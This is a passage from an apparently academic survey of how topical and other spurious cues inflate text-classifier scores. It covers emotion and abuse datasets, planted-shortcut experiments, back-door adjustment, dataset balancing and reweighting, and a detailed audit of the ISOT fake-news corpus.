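Topic causes similar problems in tasks unrelated to authorship. *Topic Bias in Emotion Classification* (Wegge and Klinger, 2023) examines collections of texts labelled with emotions such as joy, fear and sadness. For some collections, people were given an emotion and asked to describe an event that had made them feel it. People asked about sadness often write about a death, so a classifier may learn to label any text about death as sad. But someone who describes organising an aunt's funeral may be expressing pride.

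One study grouped texts by topic with a topic model, then trained a RoBERTa classifier for each topic on the texts from all the other topics. It tested each classifier on the missing topic and on the topics it had seen. The largest difference was in ISEAR, a collection of about 7,700 event descriptions, where the average F1 was 68 on seen topics and 59 on missing ones. In two other collections of event descriptions, F1 was 5 and 4 points lower on missing topics. The difference was only one point for tweets and for fairy tales.

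Unusually, leaving texts about death out of the ISEAR classifier's training data lowered its scores on every other topic. The classifier may have lost so many of its clearest examples of sadness that it could no longer recognise the emotion elsewhere. A simple rule that death means sadness can't explain the drop, since it would matter only in texts about death. One classifier trained without texts about death predicted joy for a description of a close friend dying unexpectedly. Wegge and Klinger suspect that it associated friends with the topic of love, which goes with joy in this collection.

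Wegge and Klinger also trained classifiers against a topic adversary, much as Kumar and colleagues did. On ISEAR, this raised F1 on missing topics from 59 to 65 and reduced the difference from familiar topics to 6 points. On the tweets, it lowered F1 on missing topics from 46 to 23. They conclude that the tweet classifier had depended so much on topic that it couldn't find enough other evidence of emotion. Yet before adversarial training, its F1 was only one point lower on missing topics than on familiar ones. A small drop in a topic-disjoint test is therefore weak evidence that a classifier doesn't use topic.

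### Abuse and football

Keyword searches can also create topical confounds. Abusive posts are rare on social media, so researchers often collect them by searching for words likely to accompany abuse. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined a widely used collection of about 16,000 tweets that Waseem and Hovy gathered this way. Many of the tweets discuss whether women should be football commentators, and these are often sexist. "Commentator", "football" and "announcer" were among the words most strongly associated with abuse, ahead of nearly all insults.

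Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on this collection and gave it 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It labelled 70% of them abusive, but at most 5% were. This is strong evidence that the classifier relied on topic, because the topic was familiar and only its relation to abuse had changed. Neither unfamiliar topical words nor the lower share of abusive tweets can explain so many false positives.

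A test within the original collection gave much weaker evidence of a topical confound. Removing 25 topical words from the training and test tweets lowered macro-F1 only from 80.5 to 74.7. Other topical words remained, and all the test tweets came from the same search.

The drop was larger on five other collections of abusive language, where the classifier's macro-F1 ranged from 53.0 to 61.7. Changing datasets doesn't always lower scores this much. Classifiers trained on two collections that were closer to random samples, one from Wikipedia and one from Twitter, scored about 85 on each other's data.

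In Waseem and Hovy's collection, authorship was a confound as well as topic. One account had written 99% of the racist tweets, and two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier could therefore have learned to recognise these authors, and it would then fail on other datasets too.

Wiegand and colleagues attributed many of the differences between datasets to keyword sampling, but those datasets also came from different websites. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, therefore compared sampling methods within the same source. On Wikipedia discussion pages, F1 for the abusive class was 65.6 with near-random sampling and 52.0 with topical keywords. On posts from the platform Civil Comments, the figures were 33.7 and 28.9. The choice of source made more difference than the sampling method. This finding weakens conclusions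 drawn from comparing the datasets, but not the result with the football tweets, which came from the same platform as the training data.

### Other reasons for a drop

A score can drop on new topics even if the classifier never used a topical confound, because the classifier may lack the vocabulary. For example, the film reviews used to train a sentiment classifier may not contain "unputdownable", which expresses an opinion about a book. The swapped design reduces this problem because both topics occur in training. The proportions of the classes may also change between topics, which lowers F1 even when the classifier ranks texts as well as before. Verma found that this accounted for part of a drop in the fake-news corpus.

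People may also express the target property differently in new circumstances. For *When Writing Style Drifts*, Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026) collected stories, reviews and forum posts by the same people from a German fan-fiction website. They fine-tuned a language model, Gemma 4, for authorship verification. To limit topical cues, they took same-author pairs from different stories, from reviews of different stories or from different forum discussions. The model reached an F1 of 0.89 on reviews when trained on reviews, but about 0.2 less when trained on stories or forum posts. F1 also fell by up to 0.21 as the time between two texts grew towards ten years.

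Genre and date often change along with topic in an ordinary corpus, so a researcher could easily mistake drops like these for the effect of a topical shortcut. Training on a mixture of genres helped. Gemma then reached 0.77 on pairs of one review and one forum post, nearly as high as the best score on pairs of forum posts, 0.78. Kiefer and colleagues take this as a sign that overly uniform training data causes much of the loss across genres.

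*Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, the study of research abstracts described earlier, also tested its authorship classifier on generated texts that imitated an author's style but had different content. Accuracy was at or below chance. The paper points out that this could be because the classifier failed to recognise authors on unfamiliar subjects or because the imitations were poor.

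A classifier can also keep its score on new topics by using a confound that isn't topical, such as a publisher's headline format, which stays the same when the publisher covers health instead of politics.

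## Experiments with planted confounds, and attempts to balance them away

In a natural corpus, nobody knows exactly how much a topical confound adds to a classifier's score, so some researchers build a confound of known strength into their data. They choose a cue unrelated to the target property, link it to the label in the training texts, then break or reverse the link in the test texts. A classifier that ignores the cue should score about the same either way.

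Researchers can link a cue to a label by inserting the cue, as Grunenwald and colleagues did with their token in book reviews, or by selecting texts that already contain it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a training set of 4,038 restaurant reviews that either mention ambiance and are positive or don't mention it and are negative. Another 4,279 reviews with the opposite combinations serve as test cases. Inserting a cue gives exact control over its position and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. Selection produces a more realistic confound, because customers wrote the comments about ambiance themselves, but the selected reviews may also differ in other ways.

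### Seven planted shortcuts

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, planted seven types of shortcut in three datasets. They used Yelp reviews with one to five stars, texts labelled with one of four emotions, and beer reviews rated for palate, or how the beer feels in the mouth. The first five types went into the Yelp and emotion datasets and the last two into the beer reviews:

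- Single term: the word "honestly".
- Synonym: any of 15 phrases such as "honestly" and "frankly speaking".
- Category: an opening sentence that says where the author wrote the review, naming either a country or a city.
- Register: formal or casual language.
- Author: the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway.
- Concept occurrence: an added passage about the beer's aroma or its appearance.
- Concept correlation: an added passage about aroma that is as favourable as the palate rating.

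A language model rewrote the texts for the two style shortcuts. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this may have changed the correct label for some middling reviews.

In the strongest version of the single-term shortcut, "honestly" appeared in none of the one-star Yelp reviews, 25% of the two-star reviews, 50% of the three-star, 75% of the four-star and all of the five-star. The reversed test set had the opposite pattern. If the five ratings are equally common, a rule that predicts five stars when the word is present and one star when it is absent is right 40% of the time on the normal test and never on the reversed one. BERT scored 63.4% on the normal test and 36.4% on the reversed one, so it used other evidence as well as the word.

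The table gives the drop in macro-F1, in points, from the normal to the reversed test. The Llama language models have 7, 13 and 8 billion parameters. A2R and CR are methods designed to resist shortcuts.

| Dataset and shortcut | BERT | Llama2-7b | Llama2-13b | Llama3-8b | A2R | CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, single term | 31.0 | 4.2 | 56.2 | 9.9 | 9.8 | 20.8 |
| Yelp, synonym | 20.3 | 5.9 | 14.2 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 15.3 |
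| Yelp, category | 33.4 | 4.3 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 17.2 |
| Yelp, register | 21.5 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 25.1 | 32.0 | 10.3 |
| Yelp, author | 33.4 | 5.4 | 13.4 | 8.4 | 36.2 | 21.6 |
| Emotions, single term | 48.1 | 32.0 | 11.0 | 22.9 | 15.0 | 30.8 |
| Emotions, synonym | 33.7 | 8.4 | 2.3 | 19.1 | 16.1 | 16.0 |
| Emotions, category | 42.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 34.6 |
| Emotions, register | 49.1 | 35.9 | 36.7 | 31.5 | 28.9 | 18.5 |
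| Emotions, author | 45.1 | 31.3 | 34.0 | 36.7 | 31.6 | 23.2 |
| Beer, concept occurrence | 12.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 18.8 | 6.0 |
| Beer, concept correlation | 21.1 | 2.5 | 8.9 | 22.6 | 16.5 | 21.2 |

Every model was affected by at least one shortcut. The Llama models had smaller drops than BERT in 33 of 36 comparisons, but Llama2-13b had a larger drop than the smaller Llama2-7b on all five Yelp shortcuts. On the "honestly" shortcut, its macro-F1 fell from 72.3 to 16.1. A model with a small drop can still be a poor classifier. On the Yelp category shortcut, Llama2-7b scored only 45.9 on the normal test, compared with 65.2 for BERT.

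A2R almost completely avoided the category shortcut. It uses only the sentences that seem to justify a label, so it could leave out the one about where the author wrote the review. In ordinary texts, the subject matter is rarely confined to a single sentence that can be removed.

Concept occurrence is the closest of the seven to a topical confound, and it produced BERT's smallest drop. Topical confounds may still be harmful, because the effect of a cue depends on the other evidence available, and these reviews also described the palate. The category shortcut is also relevant to topical confounds. None of the countries and cities in the test set had appeared in training, so BERT had learned to recognise the categories. Masking the place names from the training set wouldn't have removed this shortcut.

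### Other cues in language models

A planted cue can change a model's errors while leaving its accuracy almost the same. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports an experiment with COCONUT, a method in which a language model reasons in vectors instead of words. The researchers trained the model on multiple-choice questions and made C the right option 75% of the time. Accuracy on validation questions was only slightly lower than after training on the original questions, but C's share of the wrong answers rose from roughly 30% to about 70%. The kind of error revealed the shortcut, as it did in Altakrori and colleagues' swapped design.

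In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used actors' names in film reviews to find where a model processes a shortcut. They identified attention heads that focused on the names and pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review. Switching off these heads reduced the effect of the shortcut, which is evidence about the mechanism that a fall in accuracy can't provide.

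Researchers also plant cues in the examples used to adjust language models after pretraining. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) distinguishes adding a feature from narrowing the data. Adding a feature could mean putting an irrelevant date in 90% of correct answers. If the data is narrowed so that every correct answer to a maths problem lies between 1 and 5, the model might learn never to give a larger number.

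### Adjusting for a known confounder

If researchers know the confounder, they can try to make a classifier less dependent on it. Landeiro and Culotta, in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias* (2016), predicted whether 6,000 Twitter users lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. They varied the share of men who came from New York from 10% to 90% by selecting users, without changing any labels or texts, while keeping half the sample male and half from New York. At the 90% setting, the sample was 45% New York men, 45% Los Angeles women, 5% New York women and 5% Los Angeles men.

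Their method, back-door adjustment, comes from causal inference. For words x, label y and confounder z, it calculates

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(y | x, z) p(z)

In the Twitter experiment, this works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on each user's words together with an extra feature for gender.
2. For a new user, whose gender is unknown, calculate the probability of New York twice, once as if the user were a man and once as if the user were a woman.
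3. Average the two probabilities, weighted by the shares of men and women in the training data.

If the two probabilities are 80% and 40%, and half the training users are men, the result is 60%. During training, the added gender feature accounts for much of the link between gender and city, so words typical of one gender, such as "makeup" and "bestie", get weights near zero, while "brooklyn" and "dodgers" keep most of theirs. Landeiro and Culotta strengthened this effect by giving the gender feature a value of 10 instead of 1. Training penalises large weights, and a feature with a larger value needs a smaller weight to have the same influence.

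When the link between gender and city reversed between training and test, the accuracy of an ordinary classifier fell from about 85% to 60%. The stronger adjustment raised accuracy to 81%, and lowered it by only about 2 points when the link stayed the same. Training on equal numbers from all four combinations of gender and city worked about as well. But this balancing did poorly on film reviews, where the confounder was whether the film was horror. So few positive reviews were of horror films that balancing discarded most of the data.

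A follow-up paper, *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift* (Landeiro and Culotta, 2018), tested a topical confounder whose correlation with the label changed naturally over time. The task was to predict the party of members of the US Congress from their tweets, with healthcare as the confounding topic. The classifiers were trained on four-week periods in late 2013 and tested on periods from 2014 to 2016. The correlation between topic and party changed by at most 0.4, compared with up to 1.6 in the Twitter experiment. An ordinary classifier's F1 still fell from 0.785 when the correlation was stable to 0.64 when it had changed by 0.4. The adjusted classifier scored about 0.08 higher at that point, which was still below 0.785. The remaining loss may reflect incomplete adjustment or other changes in political language over those years.

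The adjustment requires the right confounder and accurate labels for it. When Landeiro and Culotta deliberately mislabelled some users' gender, the adjustment's advantage over an ordinary classifier shrank. Adjusting for gender in Yelp reviews slightly lowered the score, probably because the reviews contained few signs of the author's gender. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017) extends the method to unrecorded confounders by predicting them with a separate classifier. The method also works when the confounder is the source of the text. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) applies it to clinical notes from two institutions.

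### Should a single word predict the label?

A dataset may contain thousands of correlations that nobody has listed. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose, as a general standard, that no single word should reveal anything about the label in a task that requires understanding language. With two labels, each should have a probability of 50% given any one word. Even "amazing" shouldn't predict a positive film review, because a reader must also notice whether the writer negated it or was being sarcastic. They accept that using the word helps if the aim is only to classify reviews accurately, but their standard is for testing whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment.

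They model biased data collection as rejection. Suppose that the two labels are equally common among texts containing a word, but the people building the dataset reject a fraction r of those with the second label. The first label's share among the remaining texts is then

1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.2, the share is about 56%, however many texts people collect this way. More data only makes the bias easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues measure the evidence with

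z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p̂ is the label's observed share among the word's n occurrences and p₀ is its expected share. SNLI has three labels, so p₀ is one third. If a word goes with one of them 36% of the time, z is only 0.6 after 100 occurrences but 5.7 after 10,000. The second value is significant even after a strict correction for testing 28,000 words, which requires a z of about 5.

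Many SNLI words exceeded the threshold, including ordinary ones such as "for", "to", "there" and "near". To see whether a model had learned these links, Gardner and colleagues gave ALBERT single words in place of a premise or hypothesis. The average probability ALBERT gave to entailment was 14.7 points higher for the 50 words most strongly linked to that label than for the 50 most weakly linked. The differences were 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. One-word inputs are unnatural, as the researchers acknowledge, so the model might treat the same words differently in a sentence.

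The test finds correlations but doesn't distinguish topical confounds from legitimate evidence. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) illustrates the difference with "the pizza was amazing". Suppose reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, so that "pizza" and "amazing" both predict a positive review. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment label unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The link with pizza is also less likely to hold elsewhere, since it is easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as a criticism.

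A word may also matter without predicting anything by itself. If half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones contain a negation, "delicious" is equally common in both, because "wasn't delicious" is as frequent as "was delicious". But changing "delicious" to "disappointing" would reverse the sentiment. Eisenstein concludes that people need knowledge of the task to decide which correlations are spurious. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) similarly distinguishes features that are irrelevant to the label from features that are necessary but not sufficient, and argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks.

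*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes defining a feature as spurious if it is independent of the task in the broad mixture of texts used for pretraining, which avoids having to judge each feature. The definition would catch a link that exists only in the fine-tuning data. But it could miss the link between mentioning Sweden and being Swedish, which probably exists in the pretraining texts too.

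### Why balancing can't be complete

One response is to balance the dataset by adding, removing or reweighting examples until the cues no longer predict the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, show why balancing single words isn't enough. In their example, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears once with each label. A model could still memorise the pairs, and would then mistake "not very good" for positive because it contains "very good".

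Balancing the pairs as well would give each pair both labels equally often, which would leave nothing to learn. The same happens in any dataset if its builders balance every combination of words up to the length of the longest text. Schwartz and Stanovsky don't know whether an intermediate level of balancing could remove the spurious correlations and still leave enough useful evidence.

They also argue that complete balancing would be undesirable, because people rely on default assumptions when a text leaves something out, for example that someone who receives a gift is happy. A dataset in which gifts appeared equally often with happiness and unhappiness couldn't teach this assumption. They would prefer training data with more varied contexts, such as negation and sarcasm, and models that can decline to answer. They make an exception for social stereotypes, where balancing is desirable even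 though it can't be complete.

These arguments are strongest against attempts to remove every correlation, and Schwartz and Stanovsky agree that partial balancing can help. In Eisenstein's example, a researcher could remove the topical confound by collecting equal numbers of positive and negative reviews of pizza, and the same for sushi. The word "amazing" would still be evidence of a positive opinion. The researcher would need to know the relevant topics and have enough texts for every combination of topic and opinion.

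### Reweighting thousands of words

Serrano, Dodge and Smith, in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tested the effect of balancing thousands of words at once. They weighted how much each example counted in training so that, among the examples containing each word, the labels were as close as possible to equally common. For SNLI, they did this for 3,866 words.

The first two result columns show how far, on average, the label shares for single words were from equal. The last two show how far, on average, the label shares for 200 random pairs of neighbouring words were from the dataset's overall shares.

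| Dataset | Single words, before | Single words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

The weights made single words less informative but word pairs more informative, the problem Schwartz and Stanovsky described. On a fourth dataset, MNLI, the method made even single words less balanced.

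Serrano and colleagues then fine-tuned RoBERTa on the weighted data. For the words most strongly linked to each label, they compared the model's accuracy on test examples containing those words that had the usual label with its accuracy on those that had another label. A permutation test gave the probability of such a large advantage for the usual labels if the model's errors were random. On SNLI, the p-values from three training runs were at most 2.2 × 10⁻²³ before reweighting and at most 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ afterwards. On QQP, the highest p-value rose from 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. On QNLI, where the evidence was already weak before reweighting, all three were above 0.25 afterwards.

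Strong evidence of bias remained on two of the three datasets. The p-values don't measure how much bias remained, because they depend on the number of test examples as well as the gap in accuracy. A gap could also arise because examples with unusual labels are harder or more often mislabelled. Pretraining can't be the only source of the bias, though, because networks trained from scratch on the weighted data also did significantly better on examples with the usual labels on all three datasets.

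Reweighting has few examples to draw on when a word appears almost entirely with one label. In SNLI's training set, "nobody" appears in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 other examples. To make the three labels equally common for this word alone, each of the 13 would need, on average, about 364 times the weight of a contradiction. A model could memorise 13 examples without learning how "nobody" works in other sentences. Serrano and colleagues conclude that reweighting existing data may not be enough to remove bias from models. Their evidence comes from short English texts and one reweighting method. New examples with more varied uses of "nobody" might work better.

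### From planted cues to natural topics

A planted cue can act as a positive control for the tests in earlier sections, as the grammar task did for shuffling. If a researcher trains a classifier to rely on a planted cue and a test fails to detect that reliance, the test isn't sensitive to that kind of confound. Feng and colleagues used code words this way to show that partial-input baselines can miss some cues. A second classifier, trained on the same texts without the link between cue and label, can show whether the test gives false positives.

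A test that passes such a check may still miss a natural topical confound. A researcher can delete "honestly" and leave the rest of a review intact, but a natural topic involves many words and may overlap with the target property, as death does with sadness. Researchers also usually have to infer topics from keywords or a topic model, which introduces the kind of labelling errors that weakened Landeiro and Culotta's adjustment.

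*UNMASK* intervenes on natural cues, much as researchers can with planted ones. A language model proposes patterns in the training texts and writes each one as a short program that checks whether a text contains it. The method keeps a pattern only if it predicts a label in two separate parts of the data. A language model then edits each remaining pattern out of some examples while trying to preserve the correct label, and the researchers measure whether the classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern falls.

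On MNLI, BERT depended on nine of the ten patterns tested and RoBERTa on six, although both were trained on the same data. In sentiment classification, the method found patterns that predicted the label but none that the classifier depended on. The MNLI results for individual patterns are less certain, because when an example contained several patterns, the language model normally edited it to remove them all at once. Removing a whole topic would be harder, because it could require rewriting most of the text.

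## An audit of a fake-news corpus

Verma applied several of the tests described so far to one corpus, the ISOT or Kaggle "Fake and Real News" collection. Judging whether an article is true usually takes evidence from outside the text, so Verma asked what the near-perfect scores on this corpus measure.

### How the corpus was built

The corpus has 21,417 real articles, all from Reuters, and 23,481 fake ones from websites that fact-checking organisations had flagged. The label therefore depends on the publisher, although an unreliable website can publish accurate articles. In *Yesterday's News*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024) show that publisher labels can differ widely from the credibility of individual articles. They read 157 articles from another corpus with publisher-level labels, sampled across all classes of publisher, and judged only 30 of them non-credible.

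Verma describes the problem formally by writing each document as a pair, d = (s, c). Here c is the content that bears on whether the article is true, and s is the provenance signature, the style, formatting and editorial habits of the publisher. If y is the label, the problem is that

I(s; y) in the corpus ≫ I(s; y) in deployment

The publisher's habits predict the label much better in the corpus than they would in use. No publisher in the corpus has articles with both labels, so a rule based on the publisher's habits, s, can fit the training data as well as one based on the content, c. Topic belongs to both s and c, because a publisher's choice of subjects is one of its habits and an article's subject is part of its content.

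Each article also has a subject field. Reuters articles have the value "politicsNews" or "worldnews", while each fake one has one of six other values, such as "politics", "left-news" or "Middle-east".

### Removing the obvious cues

A classifier that saw only the subject field reached an F1 of 1.000. This is a partial-input baseline, like the hypothesis-only classifiers for SNLI. The perfect score comes from the category names, since "politicsNews" and "politics" refer to the same subject but are different strings. This may be why *FakeSwarm* (2023), which describes a detector tested on the same corpus, calls the subjects useless for telling the classes apart.

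However, the real and fake articles seem to cover different topics. About 47% of the real articles are world news, while only 3% of the fake ones are in the one category named after a foreign region.

Other fake-news benchmarks have similar leaks. *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection* (2021) reports state-of-the-art results on the Twitter16 dataset using only the first three digits of each tweet's ID, which contain information about its date.

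Verma next trained a logistic regression on the articles' titles and bodies. Its inputs were single words and pairs of neighbouring words, weighted by TF-IDF, which gives more weight to terms that are frequent in a text but rare in the corpus. The table shows how F1 changed as Verma removed the other two obvious cues.

| Input | F1 |
|---|---|
| Subject field only | 1.0000 |
| Title and body | 0.9935 |
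| Title and body, duplicates removed | 0.9865 |
| Title and body, agency's name removed | 0.9886 |
| Title and body, both removed | 0.9814 |

Verma attributes the drop from 0.9935 to 0.9814 to removing all three cues, but the classifier that scored 0.9935 already did not use the subject field. The drop of 1.21 points therefore measures only the effect of removing the duplicates and the agency's name. It is small in absolute terms, although the distance from a perfect score nearly triples.

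The agency's name appears in 99.21% of real articles and 0.04% of fake ones, so a rule that labelled an article real whenever it contained "(Reuters)" would be right about 99.6% of the time. But removing the name made little difference to the score, because other words provided almost the same information.

### Classifying without word order

A classifier that uses only single words gives the same answer when the text is shuffled, so training one on the original text is equivalent to training it on shuffled text. Verma's single-word classifier reached an F1 of 0.9801. Adding word pairs, which preserve some local order, raised this only to 0.9814, so that order evidently helped little. The classifier also could not have reconstructed the original word order, because it only adds up a weight for each term.

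The result is surprising because *Interpretable Fake News Detection with Topic and Deep Variational Models* (2022) had inferred from word clouds that word frequencies alone don't separate ISOT's real and fake posts well. A word cloud mainly shows the most common words, while a classifier can combine thousands of small differences. Verma's classifier reached 0.9265 even with only the titles.

The classifier also needed few training examples. It scored 0.9334 with 543 articles, 2% of the usual number. With 135 articles it scored 0.6802, not far above the 0.63 it would get by labelling every article fake.

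To test whether a few words were responsible, Verma deleted the words with the largest weights, along with every word pair that contained them. F1 fell to 0.9600 without the top 100 words and to 0.9263 without the top 1,000. If we take 0.63 as chance, the classifier kept about 84% of its above-chance F1 with the top 1,000 removed.

Verma concludes that the classifier relies on house style, which is spread over too many words to filter out. Many of the top 20 words support this. "Said" and the names of weekdays are typical of agency reports, while "featured", "image" and "getty" come from picture credits on websites. But the list also includes "obama", "republican" and "minister", which could reflect differences in subject. Some words may reflect both. "Hillary" suggests an article about Hillary Clinton, but also a publisher that uses politicians' first names.

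The deletion can't separate topic from style because Verma chose the words by weight, whether or not they were topical. Counts of words and word pairs can't do so by themselves either. That would take texts in which topic and style vary independently, such as articles by both kinds of publisher on the same events.

### New subjects and new class proportions

Verma also trained classifiers on some subjects and tested them on others. The training articles were Reuters' political news and the fake articles marked "News", "politics" or "left-news". The test articles were Reuters' world news and the fake articles marked "Government News", "US_News" or "Middle-east". The main classifier was passive-aggressive, a linear type that adjusts its weights whenever it gets a training example wrong or only narrowly right. It had done best on the validation articles after the duplicates and the agency's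 name were removed.

Its F1 fell from 0.9905 on a random split to 0.8067 on the new subjects. But the share of fake articles had also changed, from 46.1% in the random test set to 11.9% in the new one. F1 depends on this share, so Verma recalculated it on samples with the original proportions:

1. Keep all the fake test articles, about 1,310, and the classifier's predictions for them.
2. Draw about 1,530 of the 9,700 or so real articles at random, so that 46.1% of the sample is fake.
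3. Calculate F1 from the existing predictions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 20 samples, and average the results.

This prior-matched F1 was 0.9427. Resampling doesn't retrain the classifier or change its threshold, so the error rates stay the same on average. The classifier found 95.0% of the fake articles and wrongly flagged about 5.5% of the real ones. In the full test set, it produced about 530 false alarms and 1,246 correct detections, a precision of 70%. With only 1,530 real articles, there would be about 84 false alarms and a precision of 94%.

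The same calculation works without sampling. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, gives a formula equivalent to

F1 = 2R / (R + f/r + 1)

where R is recall, f is the share of real articles wrongly flagged, and r is the number of fake articles for each real one. The formula also gives a combination that Verma didn't report, the old error rates with the new proportions.

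| Error rates | 46.1% fake | 11.9% fake |
|---|---|---|
| As on the random split: recall 98.8%, false alarms 0.6% | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| As on the new subjects: recall 95.0%, false alarms 5.5% | 0.943 | 0.807 |

The table suggests that the new class proportions lowered F1 as much as they did because the false-alarm rate had also risen almost tenfold, and there were many more real articles to flag wrongly. Verma attributes most of the fall to the proportions and a poorly placed threshold, but with the original error rates, the new proportions would have lowered F1 by less than two points. A split by date supports this reading, since the classifier's F1 was still 0.9774 when only 11.3% of the test articles were fake.

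Some of the extra false alarms came from the threshold. The best threshold for the new subjects would have raised F1 from 0.8067 to 0.8887, but finding it requires the test labels. About 60% of the training articles for this split were fake, which would also have made the classifier more likely to label an article fake.

Average precision fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475. It doesn't depend on a threshold, but it does depend on class proportions. Williams shows that precision at any given recall falls as positives become rarer, so average precision falls too. Verma is therefore not quite right to treat the 5.2-point loss as unaffected by class proportions. AUC is unaffected by them, and it fell from 0.9995 to 0.9872, which means that the chance of ranking a random real article as more suspicious than a random fake one rose from 0.05% to 1.3%. The classifier did get worse at distinguishing real articles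 from fake ones, but the 5.2-point loss isn't a like-for-like measure of how much.

The cause of the loss is less clear. Verma notes that the subject field may also reflect a publisher's sections and the date of collection. The subjects aren't entirely new either, since "politics" and "Government News" probably overlap. And because Reuters wrote all the real articles in both sets, a classifier could still recognise its house style. The high AUC on the new subjects is therefore no evidence that the classifier could judge veracity.

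### A stronger classifier does worse

To test whether a more capable model would learn to use better evidence, Verma fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT with about 66 million parameters, on the same articles. The linear classifier in the table is the passive-aggressive one.

| Measure | Linear, random split | Linear, new subjects | DistilBERT, random split | DistilBERT, new subjects |
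|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.9905 | 0.8067 | 0.9993 | 0.2592 |
| Prior-matched F1 | 0.9905 | 0.9427 | 0.9993 | 0.6886 |
| F1 at the best threshold | 0.9918 | 0.8887 | 0.9997 | 0.8023 |
| Average precision | 0.9995 | 0.9475 | 1.0000 | 0.8711 |
| AUC | 0.9995 | 0.9872 | 1.0000 | 0.9654 |

DistilBERT did better than the linear classifier on the random split but worse by every measure on the new subjects, where it labelled about 77% of the real articles fake. Its validation F1 of 0.9995 did not reveal this weakness because the validation articles covered the same subjects as the training articles.

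Five training runs with different random seeds gave an average F1 of 0.2575 on the new subjects, and average precision was below the linear classifier's in all five. But these runs used one model and one set of training settings, so they don't show that larger models in general rely more on shortcuts.

Verma's explanation is that DistilBERT had learned the publishers' habits more precisely. House style can't be the whole explanation, because a model that recognised Reuters in any article should also have recognised its world news. The false alarms suggest that DistilBERT had partly learned the topics of Reuters' political news, though this isn't certain, because Reuters' political and foreign reports may also differ in style.

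The comparison with the linear classifier isn't exact either. DistilBERT received punctuation and digits, which Verma had removed from the linear classifier's input. ISOT's builders had left punctuation mistakes in the fake articles, so DistilBERT had an extra cue to an article's source. This cue may have helped DistilBERT on the random split, but it can't easily explain why the model did worse on the new subjects.

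If we use DistilBERT's score on the random split as the intact score, the retained share for single words is about 95%. The remaining 5% includes whatever DistilBERT gained from punctuation and pretraining as well as from word order.

### Testing on short claims

Verma then trained the classifiers on all 38,826 articles left after removing duplicates and tested them on 1,267 statements from LIAR, a collection of political statements rated by the fact-checker PolitiFact. Verma combined LIAR's six ratings into two classes. AUC was 0.54 for logistic regression, 0.56 for the passive-aggressive classifier and 0.57 for DistilBERT. All three were less accurate than labelling every statement real, which is right 56.35% of the time.

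These results show that high scores on ISOT don't carry over to judging individual claims. They are weaker evidence about what the classifiers had learned, because LIAR differs from ISOT in form as well as source. LIAR's statements average 18 words, compared with 415 for ISOT articles, and have no headlines, picture credits or agency phrasing. A classifier that had learned some genuine signs of unreliable reporting might find none of them in a single sentence. The audit didn't include a classifier trained on LIAR itself, which would have shown how much the wording of these statements can reveal about their truth.

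### Testing on new publishers

Full articles from publishers absent from the training set would make a cleaner test, but ISOT can't provide one because all its real articles come from Reuters. Bozarth and Budak ran this test on two larger collections with many publishers in each class (*Toward a Better Performance Evaluation Framework for Fake News Classification*, 2020). One classifier, which used words and word pairs, had an AUC of 0.97 when training and test articles came from the same websites, but 0.72 when the test articles came from new websites.

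Bozarth and Budak had already removed about 4,100 words and phrases that named news sites. They suggest that habits of style still identified the publishers, such as the *New York Times*'s custom of calling the president "Mr.". Unfamiliar websites may also cover different subjects, so topic could explain part of the drop.

The results also depended on the dataset. Another classifier, tested on articles from websites it had seen in training, had an AUC of 0.96 on a collection of general news but 0.78 on articles about the 2016 US presidential candidates. Real and fake articles in the election collection probably covered more similar subjects, so topic was less useful for telling them apart. But that collection also had about ten times as many websites, which would make it harder to learn the characteristics of each one.

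The ranking of the five classifiers also depended on the measure. On unfamiliar websites in the election collection, one came second by AUC but fourth by F1.

Verhoeven and colleagues tested how the number of publishers in the training data affects a classifier's performance, using a corpus of 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers. They measured performance by Matthews correlation, which has a maximum of 1. With many publishers in the training data, the score was about 0.1 lower on new publishers than on familiar ones. When they kept only the most prolific publisher for each reliability rating, the gap grew to 0.5, although the classifier still had hundreds of thousands of training articles. They warn that the problem may be especially serious in datasets with a single reliable source, such as ISOT.

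### Separating the writer from the truth

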